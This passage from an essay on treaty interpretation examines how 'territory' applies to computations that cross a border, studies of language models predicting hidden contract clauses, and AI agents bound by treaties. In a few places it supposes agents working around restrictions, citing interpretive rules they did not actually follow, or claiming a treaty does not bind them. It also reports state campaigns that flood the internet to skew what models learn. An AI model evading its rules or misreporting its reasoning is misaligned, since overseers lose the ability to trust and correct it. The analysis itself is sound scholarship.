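Even location gives an uncertain answer. If neither half would suffer without the other, each power could say that no suffering takes place on its side. The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a similar argument in 1927, after a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people. France argued that its officer had acted only aboard a French vessel. The court found his carelessness there inseparable from the deaths on the Turkish ship, and held by its president's casting vote that Turkey could prosecute him. States later changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the court's reasoning about a single event in two places seems sound,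 and it would make both powers answerable for the computation.

That is probably the best reading of this clause. The powers are very unlikely to have meant to leave a strip of machinery where nobody was responsible for suffering, and either of them could at least switch off the machines on its own side. For the right to leave, however, the power to exclude and confine would matter most, because if the computation were a person who wanted to go, whoever holds the control server could keep them in. For the clause that divides resources, location is the natural choice, since it settles who gets the electricity and the metal.

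The objection to reading the word differently in each clause is that the powers agreed on one border and used one word for what lay on either side of it. Different readings make the border harder to predict, and clever owners will arrange their machines to take advantage. A registry could reduce this problem. Countries that launch a satellite together agree which of them will register it, and the two powers could likewise have required every computation that crosses the border to have one home jurisdiction. The risk is that owners would register their computations wherever the rules are laxest, as shipowners often do with their ships. The powers would therefore need to keep the ban on suffering binding on both of them, wherever a computation was registered.

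### How to tell extension from replacement

If "territory" keeps its meaning through steady extension, people who know the earlier uses should be able to predict the later ones. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the record up to some date and asking them to predict what "territory" covered after the next dispute. The test would need to include failed extensions, such as the Bogotá claims, and disputes the lawyers didn't already know. If the lawyers predicted well from the concept alone, an enforcer could reasonably extend the term to new cases in the same way. If they predicted well only after learning which states stood to gain, the past extensions would mostly be a record of bargains, and an enforcer who extended the term further would be guessing at a bargain that nobody had made.

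More evidence may come from the UN talks, if they produce an agreed rule on space resources, or from a court that has to rule on a country with no land left. The most direct evidence for the two powers would come from a real dispute over a computation running in two countries at once, in which location, jurisdiction and control favoured different sides. If courts in several countries independently chose the same one of the three, that would be a good sign that "territory" still has a core. So far, the shelf, the farm, the data embassy and the drowning island suggest that people keep whichever part of the concept serves the purpose at hand.

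## Can an AI enforcer recover what the parties meant?

An enforcer might keep whichever part of "territory" served the parties' purpose, follow a word's present meaning because the parties intended that, or ask what the signatories would have said. Each approach requires inferring from the text and its setting what people wanted. Even fixed-meaning interpretation requires some of this inference, because someone has to decide where the text stops being evidence and the enforcer's discretion begins. Contract scholars have mostly assumed that the evidence runs out quickly, so that a judge who fills a gap is largely making a choice. In 2026 two law professors tested that assumption on people and on language models.

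### Guessing a hidden clause

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict what it provided. In the first contract, an agency had booked a rapper for a concert. In the imagined dispute, the rapper slipped, fell and had to cancel shortly before the show. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers to whether the agency could still claim its commission. It could, because the hidden clause gave it the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In the second contract, an injured worker settled his claim without telling his lawyers, who still wanted their fee. In the third, a tea company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them.

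Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The 465 lay readers averaged 55 per cent, and 77 law students did slightly better. The 48 practising lawyers and judges reached 59 per cent, although their lead over the other groups was not statistically significant. Six language models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88 per cent of the time.

The models did less well on details. Models and people who answered the first question correctly got a second one, about the clause's limits or the sum owed. Models got both questions right 54 per cent of the time and people 26 per cent; guessing would give about 6 per cent. In the bottle case, none of the 84 model runs that got the first question right also got the second. Nearly all chose the price listed in the contract's first section, but the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price or the cost of materials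 and storage.

Three contracts are a small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the American securities regulator in 2026. The models were right 87 per cent of the time. Two of the models had published cutoff dates for their training data, and they did equally well on the 112 contracts filed after those dates, so they can't simply have remembered the answers.

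### Usual terms and unusual ones

A reader can predict a missing clause from what similar contracts usually provide or infer it from the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to the first method and one-third to the second. To separate the two methods, they withheld the three original contracts, then rewrote those contracts to favour the other side. They also had a model classify the 119 hidden clauses by whether each followed the normal commercial or legal default.

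| What the models had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
| The three contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| The 119 contracts, where the hidden term was conventional | 94% |
| The 119 contracts, where the hidden term was unconventional | 60% |

The models' 60 per cent on unconventional terms is better than it looks, because a model that only recited conventional terms would have scored almost nothing. The models must have been using the text. Arbel and Hoffman also note that 60 per cent beats every group of people they tested, but that comparison is worth little because the lawyers' 59 per cent comes from different contracts.

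In another, less encouraging test, they gave models a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute under each of 145 contracts, and picked out the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without seeing the contract. On these, reading the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent. It corrected a misleading first impression, but the models still did no better than guessing.

For a very long agreement, this weakness matters more than the 88 per cent, because after a concept has changed there may be no similar deals to learn from. Even the unconventional clauses concerned familiar things. One let a company sublicense its rights to anyone without asking, which is unusual, but the models had presumably seen many licences. There are no such examples for the copied woman. The nearest familiar contracts concern software, which its owner normally keeps, and a model that relied on them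 might rule that she must stay, without any evidence that the two powers wanted this. Newer models may read more carefully, but they would still have no similar deals to learn from.

Consulting several models may not reveal the mistake. All six models missed the same five contracts out of 119, and a model-assisted check found that each of the five hidden clauses reversed a convention. If each model had erred independently 13 per cent of the time, the chance that all six would miss even one contract in common would have been less than one in a thousand. A panel of models could therefore agree on a wrong answer just when a case is unlike anything in their training.

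When an experimenter hides a clause, the rest of the contract can also contain clues to what it said. Another section of the concert contract provided that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, which revealed much of the answer. If the signatories never thought of a question, the contract has no such cross-references to help answer it.

### Is there a right answer to check against?

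Arbel and Hoffman designed the experiment partly to answer critics of their earlier paper, *Generative Interpretation* (2023), which argued that language models were already good enough to interpret many contracts. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein objected that the models' answers were unreliable and that nobody had shown what the answers measured.

Their example of unreliability comes from a case in which an American judge, Kevin Newsom, tried asking models whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, 1,000 times in each of two wordings. When they began by asking for the "ordinary meaning" of the word, it answered yes 12.4 per cent of the time and no 7.8 per cent. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?", the figures were 6.6 and 42.4 per cent. (The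 remaining answers were "maybe".)

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that users can easily steer a model towards the reading they already favour. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, conclude that training on huge amounts of text isn't enough to prepare models to judge ordinary meaning. In the abstract under the paper's earlier title, *Not ready for the bench*, they report that models' answers matched people's only weakly to moderately, and that changing a question's format could lead to wildly different conclusions.

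The legal scholar Jonathan Choi likewise found that models' judgments depended heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's figures to calculate how often rewording reversed GPT-4.1's verdict. In two of Choi's five cases this happened at most 3 per cent of the time, but in two others it happened 28 to 52 per cent of the time. They point out that all five cases came from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts. That is a fair defence of using models in routine work, but an enforcer would want help mainly with contested questions.

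Grimmelmann and colleagues' deeper objection is that legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth", or known right answer, to test a model against. They cite Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who found that the model Claude decided 27 of 37 Supreme Court cases the way the Court had. Measured against the Court's decisions, Claude was 73 per cent accurate. But Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's, and anyone who agrees with him can't use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

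The hidden clauses answer this objection when the parties agreed on a term, because researchers can check a prediction against what they agreed. Earlier methods, such as Canfil's contest with lawyers and an imaginary satellite, could only compare readers with one another. However, the design can't supply a right answer where the parties never had one. Arbel and Hoffman accept that it reveals little about parties who disagreed, or who did not want a court to fill the gap, and they suspect that most live contract disputes are of these kinds. In a case that nobody foresaw, the enforcer is looking for a hypothetical bargain, which has no text to check a prediction against.

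The experiment also doesn't fully answer the worry about prompts. The six models gave similar answers under different settings and with the options in different orders, but nobody was trying to slant the question, as a power with a valuable computer at stake would. Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties add a "choice of model" clause, which names the model and the procedure before any dispute arises. Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that such clauses are worth the trouble, because parties who can agree on every detail that might change the outcome could settle the expected disputes directly. This is a good argument about disputes that parties can foresee, but it is weaker for the two powers, who could have agreed in advance on a procedure but not on the rights of a copied mind.

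They would also have had to choose between a fixed model and its successors. If a clause names a model but no version, Arbel and Hoffman would read it as including later versions. Those versions would be trained on the new science, but also on later uses of "human", including any that a self-interested power had encouraged. A model frozen on signing day would keep the old usage, but someone would have to explain copied minds to it, and its verdict might depend on the explanation, as a stored delegate's might.

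The same clause is also useful before signing, when both parties can ask the chosen model to invent awkward cases and predict how it would resolve them. If the two powers had seen a prediction about copied minds and left the text unchanged, a later enforcer would have some evidence that they accepted the predicted resolution. But one of them might have disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal, so the enforcer should also consult the negotiating record.

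### Agents that obey a treaty

AI systems may also have to interpret agreements to govern their own conduct. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt and Caputo, 2026) describes a broad programme of using law to guide AI systems, and lists which laws a system should follow among its open questions. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes one answer for states, in which AI agents would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. An agent's reading of the treaty would limit only its own actions, whereas a court's reading might bind others.

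Maas and Olasunkanmi would have the agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation as a baseline. They urge states to set out a treaty's aims clearly, because an agent given only a list of restrictions may find ways around them. States could also write their own rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes. Because agents can search very long documents, the text could cover far more contingencies than diplomats normally include, and some rules could apply only if a particular technology appears.

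In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to resolve doubts about the document's meaning by choosing the reading that makes it most coherent, judged by the text, the company's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's own understanding of the company's broader intentions. This is close to purposive interpretation, with an author who can still correct mistakes. The two powers couldn't just copy this instruction, because rivals may have had few broader intentions in common, and after some centuries there might be nobody left to correct mistakes.

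Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that problems remain. A government's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their employer, and governments may want agents that do the same. Each side's agents would then follow a slightly different treaty. Nobody can yet be sure that the reasoning an agent writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer, so an agent could cite the Vienna rules without having followed them. There is also less reason to assume that an AI system shares the drafters' concepts than that a human judge does. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could instead test the agents until everyone accepts their answers. This would work for cases the testers can think of, but might not work for others.

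It is also unclear who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Maas and Olasunkanmi would treat anything an agent does as an act of the state that deploys it. But the official commentary on the rules of state responsibility requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" for an act of the state. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that someone has usually configured or instructed the agent, which may be enough. An agent might also argue that a treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to it. The parties could prevent this by naming the agents in the treaty.

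Evidence of how states have applied a treaty can also be faked. Deeks and Hollis, whom Maas and Olasunkanmi quote, warn that how a model represents international law may depend more on the volume of its data than on where the data came from. States would then have a reason to flood the internet with their preferred readings. In 2025, a pro-Russian network of websites and accounts was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Models also make up evidence on their own. ChatGPT once listed Australia among the countries that had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, then said when pressed that there was no evidence of this.

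Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the agents could help keep a treaty's meaning stable. Each might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and if these counted as state practice, they would form a large, well-documented record that would be hard to falsify. But, as with the Sabbath ban on electricity, years of consistent decisions wouldn't show that the first ones were right.

### A test with older texts

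Researchers could test whether a model can recover intentions across a conceptual change by training one only on texts from before the change and asking it about later cases. For example, they could give a model trained on texts up to 1869 the Telegraph Act and a description of the telephone in the language of the time, then ask it to predict whether Parliament would have included the telephone. Less text survives from earlier periods, so the model might fail because it had learned too little. The researchers would therefore need to compare it with a second model trained on the same amount of later text.

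It is harder to find right answers to test a model against. Court rulings can't serve as those answers, because whether courts got it right is part of the question. Drafters sometimes live to see the change, as Thomson did with his definition of "telegraph", but they may not say what they meant until a lawsuit has given them a reason to prefer one answer. Negotiating records are a better source. Researchers could train a model on texts up to 1971, give it the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without Agreed Statement D, and ask what the two sides had decided about defences based on new physical principles. The negotiators wrote down an answer, but they could do so only because they had foreseen the possibility, so even a perfect score would leave cases like the copied woman's untested.

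For those cases, researchers could change the agreement's stated purpose and see whether the ruling changes too. They might give the model two versions of the powers' agreement, identical except for the preamble. In one, the powers declare that nobody should have to live under a government they wish to leave. In the other, they say they want migration at a pace each side can absorb. The model then rules on ten million copies who ask to cross the border on the same night. If it gives the same ruling for the same reasons under both preambles, it is probably following some convention rather than the parties' aims. If the rulings differ in the way the preambles suggest, the model is at least using the stated purpose, though nobody could check whether the two powers would have agreed with its rulings.
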